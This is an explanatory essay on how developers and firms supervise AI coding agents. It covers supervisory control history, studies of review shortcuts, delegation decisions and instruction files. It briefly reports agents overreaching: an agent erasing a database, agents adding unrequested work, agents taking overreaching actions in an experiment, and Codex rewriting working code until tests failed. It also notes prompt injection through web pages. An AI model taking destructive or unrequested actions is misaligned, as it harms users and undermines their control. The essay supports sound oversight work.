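# How workplaces supervise AI work: practices learned from large-scale deployment

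## What supervising AI work involves and how its practices form

Supervising AI work, generally called oversight, means directing, watching, checking, stopping and correcting what an AI system does on a person's behalf. It includes what people do before, during and after the work. The need for oversight grew when companies and public bodies began giving AI systems whole tasks instead of only asking them for answers. Programmers started doing this early, so software development has the fullest record of oversight in practice.

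In a typical case, a developer at an online shop has to add a discount field to the checkout page. She gives the job to an AI agent, a system that plans and takes a series of actions with tools, such as editing files or running commands, to reach a goal that a person has set. She describes the field and names the files the agent must not change, but lets it decide how to build the field. This is delegation, which means giving a system a task along with some of the decisions about how to do it. Before starting, the agent reads the team's standing instructions, a file of rules and context that applies to every task. It occasionally stops with a permission prompt, a request to allow a particular action, unless she has switched on auto-approve, which lets it continue without asking. At the end, she reviews the changes, runs the tests, asks for one correction and submits the result as a pull request,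 a packaged change that colleagues review before it joins the main code.

When a developer submits a pull request under her name, colleagues will come to her if the checkout breaks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) quotes a developer who reads and approves every line because other people make decisions in meetings assuming the developer knows exactly how the code works.

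The developer is "in the loop" when the agent must wait for her approval before it acts, and "on the loop" when it acts while she watches and can step in. Many writers use "human in the loop" more loosely, for any arrangement that includes a person. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to three fields that gave the person different jobs: preventing harm in aviation, authorising consequential actions in autonomous weapons, and supplying feedback for training in machine learning. A developer who answers a permission prompt may be doing all three.

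### The supervisor's job before AI agents

Engineers encountered this division of labour decades ago in autopilots, power stations and industrial robots. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called the human side of it supervisory control. The standard description comes from *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop of nine experts that the US National Research Council's Committee on Human Factors convened in 1983. In its five-step cycle, the supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors its execution while making small adjustments, intervenes when the automatic controller has to be bypassed, and learns from the experience to plan better. Sheridan's own research report of the same year, *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan,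 1984), used "teach" for giving commands, and later writers have kept that word.

The steps repeat at three speeds. The supervisor watches and adjusts continuously, returns to instructing some time after an intervention, and uses what they have learned to change the planning only at long intervals.

Sheridan and Hennessy themselves compared this kind of supervision to managing staff. A manager gives general directives, the staff turn them into detailed actions, and the staff then summarize what happened. The supervisor therefore cannot know everything that is going on and has to decide how much of the summary to believe. The report's observation about trust fits coding agents well. Operators act on how trustworthy a system seems, which may differ from how trustworthy it is. If it seems unreliable, they spend extra time checking its low-level functions, and past a certain point they would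 rather do the job themselves and would do it more efficiently.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was less hopeful about the arrangement as a whole in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about process plants, with examples from the flight deck. Her starting point is that a designer who tries to remove the unreliable human operator still leaves that operator the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, these tasks are watching the system and taking over when it fails.

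Taking over requires skill and knowledge, which fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching may have lost them. The operator also needs a sense of what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this, but someone called in by an alarm has to act with very little information. A takeover also tends to require more skill than normal operation because it usually means something has gone wrong.

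Monitoring is also hard, and Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Monitoring is also problematic in principle, because the plant owner asks the operator to judge the decisions of a computer that was installed to make them better than the operator can. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

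The time pressure mostly does not carry over to AI agents, at least in software, where a developer can leave a faulty change out of the main code and think about it overnight. The argument about knowledge carries over better. One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study wanted to make a very small change to agent-written code, something like a font size, but spent a good while working out how the code worked because somebody else, in effect, had written it. Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that prolonged use of AI systems weakens the abilities that oversight depends on. Their position paper draws on other people's studies, and the evidence on loss of skill needs separate treatment.

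### What developers do with agents

Until recently, most writing on AI oversight was conceptual or based on artificial tasks in which people looked for mistakes in an output. Two studies from 2026 instead describe how people oversee AI in ordinary practice.

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All used agents at least weekly for professional work, 12 of them daily. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers; Microsoft sells coding agents. The team had wanted a wider spread, but confidentiality agreements made developers at other firms reluctant to talk. Four forms of oversight came out of the interviews:

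- control set in advance, through settings, lists of forbidden actions and standing instructions;
- joint planning, in which developer and agent draft a plan and break the task into small pieces;
- live monitoring of the agent's actions and stated reasoning;
- review of the finished work, which participants discussed most.

The sequence is tidy partly because the interviewers asked what people did before, during and after a run, and they call this structure an organising device. Live monitoring was rare, and most participants never set out to read the agent's reasoning. They checked the result more closely when more was at stake. They sometimes reviewed code that had to fit into an existing system more strictly than they would a colleague's, but might barely check a throwaway prototype.

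In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed nineteen experienced developers, who each used their usual agent on a task from their own project. The developers worked for up to about 40 minutes while thinking aloud, then drew diagrams of how they had supervised the agent. The researchers derived seven stages from the diagrams and recordings and compared them with Sheridan's five.

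| Sheridan's step | With an autopilot or robot | With a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Set the goal, the limits and the strategy | Plan: much the same, but the written plan is also the agent's first instruction |
| Teach | Translate the plan into commands the machine can execute | Mostly absorbed into Plan; Teach now means a follow-up prompt that corrects finished work |
| Monitor | Watch the run and judge how it is going | Monitor the agent live, or Wait and do something else, then Review the finished work |
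| Intervene | Revise the commands or take direct control | Teach again, or make a Manual Fix |
| Learn | Improve one's own understanding for next time | Update Assets: write the lesson into files that guide the agent in later tasks |

The stages repeat. Developers revise the plan several times, often with the agent's help, before anything runs. They review the work again after the agent responds to a corrective prompt or after they fix something themselves. They make manual fixes when typing the change is quicker than explaining it. If they see a fundamental problem while the agent is still running, they usually stop it and return to the plan.

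The last row differs most from Sheridan's account. His supervisor learned from the work, whereas the developers wrote the lesson in a file for the machine. The file is available for every later task and to every colleague who shares it, unlike a lesson that only one person remembers. The supervisor may or may not have learned anything as well.

The close fit between the two schemes should be treated with caution. The researchers showed participants Sheridan's model before asking for the diagrams, and they acknowledge that this may have shaped what people drew. Forty minutes is also a small part of a project. The team also analysed 102 threads from three developer communities on Reddit, posted between May and August 2026. In a random sample of 30 threads, they tagged 1,114 passages by stage, of which 366 concerned review, 230 updating assets, 204 planning, and only 73 live monitoring. These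 figures do not show how developers spend their time, because they count what people chose to write about, in threads that a language model had helped to select for discussion of supervision.

Still, both teams found that people looked away while the agent worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that their participants delegated such small tasks that there was little worth watching. Some of Park and colleagues' developers looked away because the agent could run long enough for them to plan another task, supervise a second agent or, in one case, watch YouTube. A third study, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), combined 18 interviews, half of them with people working in Sweden, with a survey of 115 practitioners. It again found that people set limits beforehand, watched during the run and reviewed the work afterwards. How closely they scrutinized the agent depended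 on trust, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of an action.

If people seldom watch the agent work, they depend heavily on reviewing what it produces, and reviewers take shortcuts. Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four: developers treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, relied on skimming, and trusted the agent where they lacked the knowledge to judge its work. The last is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs. One participant had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

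Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read. Mitchell and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote that study, accept that shortcuts are practical but cite the same findings as a sign that oversight is getting weaker. The interviews cannot show how worrying the shortcuts are, since nobody counted the errors that got through.

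### How a practice forms

Developers form most of these habits through experience. According to Dhanorkar and colleagues, what developers configure in advance depends on the failures they have met or can imagine. One participant keeps adding to a list of things the agent must never delete. Another learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave an agent entirely alone, after it made a technical decision in one part of a project and contradicted it hours later. That developer now has the agent work from a specification settled beforehand.

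Supervision practices usually begin as workarounds for repeated friction. Someone keeps typing the same correction, or clicks through so many permission prompts that their attention fades, which people in the field call approval fatigue. In the threads that Park and colleagues read, a developer tired of writing the same review comments built a linter, a program that scans code for known faults, to catch the problem before the code was saved to the project. Others wrote hooks, small programs that run automatically at a fixed point in the agent's work. They preferred hooks to written guidance because a hook runs every time, while an agent may overlook a written rule in a long session. Such precautions become more widely accepted after serious incidents, of which the best-known early example is an agent from the software company Replit that erased a database.

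How far a workaround spreads depends heavily on the product's defaults. One participant in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study used the agent in its default mode and had done little with the settings. The vendor in effect chooses how such users oversee the agent, and the choice is often poor. Salerno and colleagues cite a comparison of five commercial agents by Michael and Roesner, who found that users often had to choose between burdensome manual approvals and automated decisions by a language model that they could not inspect or control very well.

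Written rules tend to come last. Some teams hold a review at each milestone and add the lessons to the files their agents read. Salerno and colleagues mention research on how such rules spread. It found that developers commonly copy "skills", reusable packages of instructions for agents, from one another, and that they adapt the operating steps but leave the limits on behaviour largely unchanged. Neither Dhanorkar's team nor Park's followed a single practice from irritation to company policy, so this sequence is an inference from many partial cases, and some companies surely write the rule first.

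Oversight can also be designed from principle. Under *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), people make decisions at defined points, which deployers match to the risk and reversibility of each action, and developers relax the approvals only once an agent's recorded performance justifies it. In Salerno and colleagues' study, by contrast, developers' scrutiny also varied with time pressure. Legal requirements are similarly top-down. Mitchell and colleagues summarise the EU AI Act as requiring that people overseeing AI systems be able to spot anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, and override or reverse what the system does. They object that such frameworks list what an overseer must be able to do, with little attention to whether a person can do it at every decision point. Bainbridge had made much the same objection about control rooms.

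Supervision practices that grow out of use are workable, because people drop the ones that aren't, but people adjust them only in response to failures they notice. A reviewer who skims and misses a fault gets no signal that skimming was a mistake, and will probably skim again.

### What the evidence can show

It therefore matters where a claim about oversight comes from. Usage logs from the firms that sell agents cover far more sessions than a researcher could observe, and they record what users did rather than what they remember doing. But the firms choose which figures to publish, and the logs reveal little about why users acted as they did. A click on "allow" looks the same whether or not the user read the command, and Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since fatigue can also produce them. Records from code archives leave a similar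 gap. One study that Salerno and colleagues cite found that pull requests written with AI merged faster and drew fewer comments than human-only ones, which could mean that the code was better or that reviewers read less of it.

Company case studies can explain how a rule, a tool and a staffing decision fit together, in detail that outsiders rarely get. But firms prefer to write up what went well, often without a comparison group, and a firm that sells the tool has a commercial interest in reporting good results.

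Interviews are the best source for reasons and workarounds, and surveys can test whether a pattern from a few interviews holds more widely. Both depend on what people report about themselves. Salerno and colleagues point to an eye-tracking study of code review in which developers' behaviour did not match their stated intentions. People can also misjudge their results. In a trial by Becker and colleagues, AI tools from early 2025 slowed down experienced developers who believed the tools had made them faster. That misjudgement is still relevant, but the slowdown itself is no longer a guide to current tools. A later field study at Microsoft, by Murphy-Hill and colleagues, linked the adoption of newer coding agents to a sustained rise in merged pull requests.

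Field trials and experiments are better at showing cause, provided that they measure the right thing. A count of merged pull requests, for example, does not measure how carefully anyone read them. An experiment by Yan, also cited by Salerno and colleagues, measured oversight directly as 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Policies that the participants wrote themselves blocked fewer overreaching actions than either case-by-case approval or an automated check, in which a second AI system passes or blocks actions in a person's place. A human had explicitly approved most of the overreach. Results like this are hard to get from interviews, but a simulated day differs from real work. Sheridan and Hennessy described this trade-off in 1984. Researchers can observe real operations with very little control, build expensive simulations, or run small laboratory studies that may leave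 out the conditions that matter.

Incident reports show in detail how a failure unfolded and which safeguard did not work. They can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many similar runs ended well or how many failures went unseen. Bainbridge noted that people report some types of error more readily than others and may disagree about where an error originated. Supervisors would most like to know the catch rate, the share of bad actions or outputs that a check stops. Calculating it requires the total number of bad ones, which is usually unknown in ordinary work.

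## Choosing what to hand over to AI

The developer who gave an agent the discount field judged that an agent could do the job, but she kept some decisions within it for herself, including which files the agent must not touch. The size of a task is a poor guide to how much control a person has given up, because they can keep nearly every important decision in a large task or none in a small one. Discussions of delegation tend to concentrate on which task to hand over rather than which decisions to keep.

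### Which decisions people keep

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) examines how people divide decisions with Claude Code, a coding agent that Anthropic sells. It draws on about 400,000 sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions, and credited each to the user or to Claude. It also sorted them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). In the checkout example, whether customers may combine two discounts is a planning decision, and the name of the file that holds the rule is an execution decision. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and about 20% of the execution decisions.

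The boundary is not always clear. The classifier treats the choice of programming language as execution, although a team may have to live with that choice for years. The percentages also give every decision equal weight, so a user who made one crucial decision and left nine trivial ones to Claude would appear to have decided very little.

A typical session had about four exchanges. Claude took around ten actions per prompt on average, and sometimes more than 100. It took about eight when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. People who leave the planning to Claude therefore tend to see less of what happens between their prompts.

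Claude also rated each user's expertise at the task, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether the user or Claude more often corrected the other. An accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce counts as an expert at that task. A prompt typically led to about five actions and 600 words of output in novice sessions, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions. Much of this gap seems to arise because experts bring different work. When the researchers controlled for the kind of work, its estimated value, the user's occupation, the month and the model, each step up the five-point expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. That compounds to roughly 40% more actions from the bottom of the scale to the top, compared with 140% more in the raw figures.

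More expert users also had more successful sessions. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if a model judged that the user had achieved the goal and the transcript contained at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests or committed code. Adjusted for task type, 15% of novices' sessions met this standard, compared with 28 to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Novices achieved at least partial success in 77% of sessions, and the other users did so in 91 to 92%. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up with no code written 19% of the time, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else. A programming background mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, and people in other jobs 29%.

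This suggests that someone deciding whether to delegate a task should ask whether they know the subject well enough to recognise a correct result. In Anthropic's data, people with a working knowledge got most of the benefit, and deep mastery added only a little. The developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study who shipped a feature in a language they barely knew would probably rate as a beginner for that task, whatever their seniority.

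The measurements have weaknesses, however. Anthropic could not see what happened after a session ended, such as whether anyone used the code. It also left out non-interactive runs, which make up a substantial share of use and presumably involve the most delegation. And because a model graded both expertise and success from the same transcript, the two scores may partly measure the same thing. For example, a user who asks Claude to run the tests looks more expert, and if the tests pass, they count as hard evidence of success. Some of the gap in verified success may therefore come from experts' habit of asking for proof. The gap in partial success is harder to explain this way, because partial success doesn't require hard evidence.

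A survey with different weaknesses found a similar pattern. JetBrains, which sells programming tools, asked more than 15,000 professional developers how they had produced their code in the previous month. *コードの8割をAIに任せる時代に突入？* (2026), an article on the Japanese technology site ITmedia, reports that 25% of developers with at least six years' experience had agents generate more than four-fifths of their code, compared with 18% of those with one or two years.

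### How much the builders of agents allow

With each prompt, Claude Code's users can change which decisions they leave to the AI. In many other workplaces, the team that builds an agent sets this in advance. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) asked such teams how much they let their agents do. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, concentrating on the 86 whose systems were in use or in a pilot. The systems covered 26 fields, most commonly finance, technology and corporate services. Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about steps, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. A step may not be the same unit as an action in Anthropic's logs, so it may be a coincidence that both studies arrived at ten.

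In one of the interviewed organisations, an agent helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The agent does each step on its own, but its builders fixed the order and the goals. Sixteen of the 20 teams used a structured workflow like this. Only one let its agent explore freely, in an isolated environment with rigorous automated tests.

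The teams said they kept runs short because some problems were too complex for longer ones, an agent might plan the same job differently each time, and long runs were slow. A more basic problem was that the agents' work was hard to check. Programmers can compile code and run tests within minutes, but Pan and colleagues found that most agents in other fields get no quick signal of whether their work is right. The insurance team may learn of a mistake only when it causes a financial loss or delays a patient's approval. Correctness failures also increased as tasks became more complex. If nobody can test the final result quickly, it makes sense for a person to check the work before the agent has built much on an early mistake.

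Besides limiting the number of steps an agent takes, teams can limit what it can do and who uses it. Another team's agent investigates faults in running software and writes a report, but an engineer has to make the repair because the agent cannot change anything. An agent that takes 50 steps but can only read files may well be safer than one that takes three steps and can send a payment. Other teams gave the agent no more access than the employee using it had, or released it first to their own staff, where mistakes did less harm and an expert was nearby.

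Pan and colleagues warn against treating their percentages as fixed estimates. The respondents came disproportionately from the researchers' professional networks, the interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas, and the systems ran on models from 2025. The typical number of steps may have risen since. Newer evidence on office work is more limited. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026), based partly on a survey of 20,000 workers, describes agents carrying out the work while people direct it and are responsible for the outcomes. This matches the division of work Anthropic describes, though both companies sell agents.

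### Autonomy in newer surveys and logs

Developers' use of agents has grown much faster than their willingness to let them work unsupervised. *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports a survey of 1,100 people conducted in late April 2026 by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. It found that 59% used agents at work, up from 31% in the site's 2025 survey. But 63% rarely or never let an agent run entirely on autopilot, 60% blocked agents from making system changes without approval, and 68% preferred a single agent to several working together.

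The site's larger annual survey, which ran from June to August 2026, suggests that being able to check AI's work easily would change their minds. According to Libnanews' *Developers* (2026), almost half of respondents trusted AI when they could easily verify its work, while only 6.6% trusted it for important decisions. Both surveys rely on people who chose to take part, and both record what respondents say they allow. Their actual settings may drift from that, since users tend to auto-approve more as they gain experience.

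OpenAI's statement *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers work that the company's researchers gave to coding agents. OpenAI reported that over half of the successful tasks in its four-to-eight-hour category involved at least one human intervention in the previous six months. The hours are an estimate of how long a person would need, and the agent may have finished much sooner. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and left out tasks whose outcome remained uncertain. The company concluded that agents still need significant human steering, especially on complex tasks.

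But an intervention in a log does not prove that the task would have failed without it. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *From Tasks to Turns*, tried to measure what a single human instruction contributes. They took saved sessions from real users and let an agent continue by itself from two points, before an instruction and after the work that followed it. The final quality was the same in 409 of 506 valid comparisons. In some of those pairs both runs may have failed, and the researchers do not claim to have isolated the effect of the instruction. Still, the result is a reason to read OpenAI's figure as how often people steer, which is probably more often than they need to.

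### When delegation saves time

A simple calculation brings the choice of task and the cost of supervision together. Delegation saves time when

briefing + checking + (chance of redoing × time to redo) < time to do the job oneself.

Suppose that the developer at the online shop has two jobs, each of which would take her 120 minutes by hand. One is the discount field, which she can check by running the tests and trying a few purchases. The other is a correction to the way the shop recalculates tax on old refunds, which she can check only by working through past orders. The numbers are invented, in minutes:

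| | Discount field | Tax on old refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing | 10 | 10 |
| Checking | 20 | 70 |
| Chance of redoing × time to redo | 0.3 × 60 = 18 | 0.6 × 90 = 54 |
| Expected total | 48 | 134 |
| Doing it herself | 120 | 120 |

She saves 72 minutes on average by delegating the discount field and loses 14 by delegating the tax correction. The discount field would still be worth delegating even if she were certain to have to redo the agent's work, because she could reuse part of the failed attempt, bringing the total to 90 minutes. The tax correction would be worth delegating if the chance of redoing it fell below about 44%, or if she could check it in less than 56 minutes. A script that compares the new results with the old orders might make that possible, and she could reuse it next time.

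The calculation leaves out the agent's running time, because the worker can do something else while the agent runs. It should include the cost of computing, at least for heavy users. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices outside customers pay.

Checking and redoing AI work takes a lot of time in practice. IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026) reports that in JetBrains's 2026 survey, 58% of developers said they had to spend more time reviewing AI output, and 42% said they had to spend more time correcting or rewriting it. Yet 76% of regular AI users said they coded faster. The time saved in writing may exceed the time added in checking, but these answers don't show whether it does. Developers can misjudge their own speed, as they did in Becker and colleagues' trial, so it is worth timing a few jobs.

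The calculation so far covers only the faults that the developer finds. Suppose that 40% of the agent's attempts at the discount field contain a serious fault and that her check catches three-quarters of them. She then redoes 30% of the attempts, as in the table, and the other 10% go into the shop with the fault. If a missed fault takes four hours on average to trace and repair, it adds 0.1 × 240 = 24 minutes to the expected time for every attempt. The total becomes 72 minutes, and delegation still saves time. If a missed fault takes more than 12 hours on average, delegation no longer saves time. Strictly, she should subtract the repair time for faults she would have missed in her own code, which makes delegation look somewhat better.

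The missed faults also explain why skimming is tempting. Suppose she halves her checking time to ten minutes and her catch rate drops to one-half. She now redoes only 20% of the attempts, and the time she sees going into each attempt falls from 48 minutes to 10 + 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 32. But she lets through twice as many faults, which take up 48 minutes per attempt instead of 24, so the total rises from 72 to 80. She sees a saving of 16 minutes, while a colleague or a customer may lose the extra 24.

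### Why easily checked work goes first

A quick and accurate check makes a task more worth delegating because it takes less of the supervisor's time and lets fewer faults through. It can also make rework less likely, because an agent that can run the check itself can correct some of its mistakes before anyone looks. Coding has this advantage over most office work, which probably explains part of its early lead in delegation.

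Within coding, developers' stated preferences mostly follow the same pattern. In its 2025 survey, JetBrains found most developers happy to let AI write routine code, documentation and summaries of changes, while they preferred to keep debugging and the design of application logic, the code that carries out a program's actual rules. A year later they would hand over much more. ITmedia's *AIエージェントを使いこなす開発者ほど「人間は不要になる」 75％が実感する“雇用の激変* (2026) gives the JetBrains figures for the tasks that developers would entrust to AI:

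| Task | Mid-2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tests | 55% | 75% |
| Refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) | 38% | 60% |
| Writing application logic | 18% | 50% |
| Reviewing code entirely | 33% | 43% |

Refactoring ranks high for delegation, as one would expect, since the old tests should still pass afterwards. Full code review ranks low, and a developer who delegates it gives up their own check on the code.

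Debugging fits this pattern less well. A developer can often confirm a repair by repeating whatever caused the fault, yet 54% of developers surveyed said they were not ready to leave debugging to AI, down from 76% a year earlier. One possible reason is that a repair can remove the symptom but leave the cause, which repeating the steps may not reveal. In Anthropic's data, fixing broken code accounted for 33% of Claude Code sessions in October 2025 and 19% in April 2026, so users were already giving the agent a lot of debugging, presumably while staying involved. Survey respondents asked about "leaving" a task to AI could have taken that to mean handing over either the work or the decisions.

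The decision to hand over a task should depend on how much harm a mistake would do, as well as how easy the work is to check. Deleting a customer's records is easy to check, but a mistake could do enormous harm because the deletion can't be undone if nobody has kept a copy. A developer can sensibly let an agent find the records but keep the decision to delete them.

### Whether people delegate too little

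Tests of AI systems suggest that they can do far more than most people ask of them. Anthropic contrasts the tasks in METR's evaluations, which would take a person hours, with the short exchanges common in its own logs. METR is a research organisation best known for measuring the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes with a 50% success rate. The gap between what systems can do and what people ask of them does not by itself show that people are holding back out of habit or fear.

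A system's success rate on test tasks is not enough to decide whether to hand it a job. A system that succeeds half the time may be well worth using if its work takes two minutes to check, but a poor choice if checking takes a day. Test tasks also come with a way to score the answer, which Pan and colleagues found much real work lacks. Their interviewees reported that a workflow adjusted to one model can break when the team installs a better one, a problem benchmark scores don't show. Some teams kept old models running for that reason.

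OpenAI's researchers are a useful test of whether reluctance is the main obstacle to handing work over to AI. They have expert knowledge, easy access to advanced models and strong encouragement to use them, so they are the people least likely to be reluctant. Their agents together put in about three workdays for each human workday. Yet the researchers still intervened in most of the longer tasks that succeeded, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what their agents produced.

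Still, some people almost certainly delegate too little. JetBrains (2026) puts about 23% of developers in a group that writes most of its code by hand, with agents generating only a tenth of the group's code. Some of these developers must have tasks like the discount field, where delegating is worthwhile even if the first attempt fails. The rise from 18% to 50% in willingness to delegate application logic also suggests that attitudes can change within a year, although the tools improved over the same period, and a survey cannot separate the two causes. At the other end, Uber reported in August 2026 that it assigns more than 70% of its code-change requests to agents, according to Libnanews. That figure counts requests, which vary greatly in size, and Uber's engineers still approve or take over some of the work.

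A firm can find out how well AI does its tasks only by testing it on them, and many have not. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 39% of teams with deployed agents had compared them with the software or people that did the job before. Three-quarters of the interviewed teams had no standard set of test cases. Teams that built one typically began with questions that experts had already answered, then added cases from real use, which experts reviewed. In regulated fields such as insurance, collecting and labelling the cases took months.

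## Giving instructions, agreeing a plan and setting limits before work starts

Someone who delegates a task to an agent has to tell it what they want, supply the background it lacks, check its plan and decide what it may access or change. Many developers put a large share of their effort into this stage because they expect it to reduce the supervision needed later.

### Writing the brief

A brief states the goal and what counts as done. One developer whom Park and colleagues observed usually writes down the situation, the success criteria and the cautions. For the discount field, the developer at the online shop might write that customers have nowhere to enter a code, that a valid code must lower the total before the shop adds tax, and that the agent must not change the payment module.

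Developers often spell out what they don't want, because agents tend to add work that nobody requested. One developer in the Reddit threads writes a "change contract" that lists the files the agent may change, the expected behaviour and what it must not touch. Another defines "done" in one line, naming a test that has to pass and the only file the agent may change. Anything else the agent does is then outside the task, even if it looks reasonable.

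How much detail to give an agent is hard to judge. Experienced programmers take requirements such as security and ease of maintenance for granted, but agents may overlook them unless someone mentions them. A participant in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study gave the example of asking for a route from X to Y with a stop at T. An agent may build only that, whereas a good programmer would also let the user set the length of the stop. Another participant kept telling the agent to use Python even though this seemed obvious. Developers couldn't always tell in advance how much guidance an agent would need, or when giving it would take more effort than the agent saved. Showing the agent what is wanted can be quicker, and some developers write the few most important lines of code themselves and have the agent complete the rest.

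### Standing instructions and what they achieve

Background that applies to every task belongs in the standing instructions, usually a text file called AGENTS.md or, for Claude Code, CLAUDE.md. The file typically covers the project's structure, the commands for building and testing it, coding conventions and how the team works. According to a census cited in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), 26.3% of 22,854 popular code repositories contain instructions for agents. Participants in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study mostly relied on prompts instead, although one called the instruction file "the most important asset".

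*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) summarises Anthropic's documentation, which advises users to add to these files when Claude makes the same mistake twice or when they find themselves typing a correction from an earlier session. The documentation also suggests adding whatever a new colleague would need to know. One developer on Reddit gives the agent a standing rule to record every mistake it makes in a separate file.

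Three studies gave agents the same coding tasks with and without an instruction file. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 300 tasks from well-known projects and 138 from less familiar ones. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had one agent recreate 124 small changes from ten projects. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested two agents on 17 tasks.

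| Study | Effect on success | Effect on time and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues | No significant change from either generated or developer-written files | Generated files raised cost by 20% and 23% on the two sets of tasks |
| Lulla and colleagues | Not measured | Median running time fell by 29% and median output by 17% |
| Khatri | No measurable change | Little change overall |

Gloaguen and colleagues' agents did follow their instructions. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, and otherwise almost never. With instructions, they also ran more tests and read more files, which helps explain the higher cost. But overviews of the project, which agent vendors recommend, did not help them find the relevant code sooner. The agents did significantly better with files written by developers than with generated ones,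 but not significantly better than with no file.

Khatri looked at the attempts that narrowly failed and found that the agents had mostly made programming errors or chosen the wrong approach. Information about the project would not have helped. The file seemed to save time in one project, where it warned that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full set about 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished roughly a quarter sooner. That comparison covers only five tasks, and the difference could be due to chance. The whole study is also small enough that, by Khatri's calculation, it would miss even a 30-point improvement in the success rate about four times in ten.

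The results on cost conflict less than they seem to. Lulla and colleagues' study found savings in running time and in the text the agent wrote, but the median total of text read and written rose by about 1%. The tasks were also small, with at most 100 changed lines. Khatri suggests another reason such studies disagree. A file can only change the outcome of tasks that an agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails, and these tasks differ from agent to agent.

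Tests also measure only part of what a team wants from standing instructions, because code can pass every test and still ignore the team's conventions, which makes it harder to change later. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) tracked the quality of projects that had adopted agents. Development sped up with or without standing instructions, but the decline in quality occurred almost entirely in projects without them. The largest difference was between having no rules and having a few pages of them. Teams that write such rules may simply be more disciplined, as the study acknowledges, so the rules may explain only part of the difference.

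Overall, the studies support giving the agent a short file of things it could not easily find out for itself. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out anything already in the project's general documentation. Research cited in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* found that prohibitions, such as a rule against restructuring unrelated code, were the most helpful rules.

### Long, contradictory and outdated instructions

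Dos Santos and colleagues examined the instruction files of 100 popular projects and found that 42 exceeded Anthropic's recommended limit of 200 lines. The longest had 1,477 lines. Fifty-eight files included rules that automatic formatting and checking tools normally enforce anyway. Sixteen contradicted themselves, including one that gave two different folders for new components. Anthropic warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between conflicting rules.

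Dos Santos and colleagues took their list of faults from practitioners' advice and did not measure the harm those faults cause. Gloaguen and colleagues found no significant effect of length on success, so the usual warning about long files may be overstated, though long files are still harder for people to keep correct.

Outdated instructions have clearer effects. In 24 of the 100 projects, nobody had changed the file since creating it, although work on the code had continued in all 24. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects whose instructions called for one convention while the existing code used another. They asked Claude Code and Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, to add a feature to each. The agents followed the outdated instructions in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but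 still mostly followed the file. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

Xu and Wu attribute this to the model receiving the instruction file as an instruction and the existing code as the output of a tool. Developers train models to give instructions priority over tool output, so that a command hidden in a web page cannot easily take over the agent. As a result, the model also gives an outdated line in the instruction file priority over the existing code.

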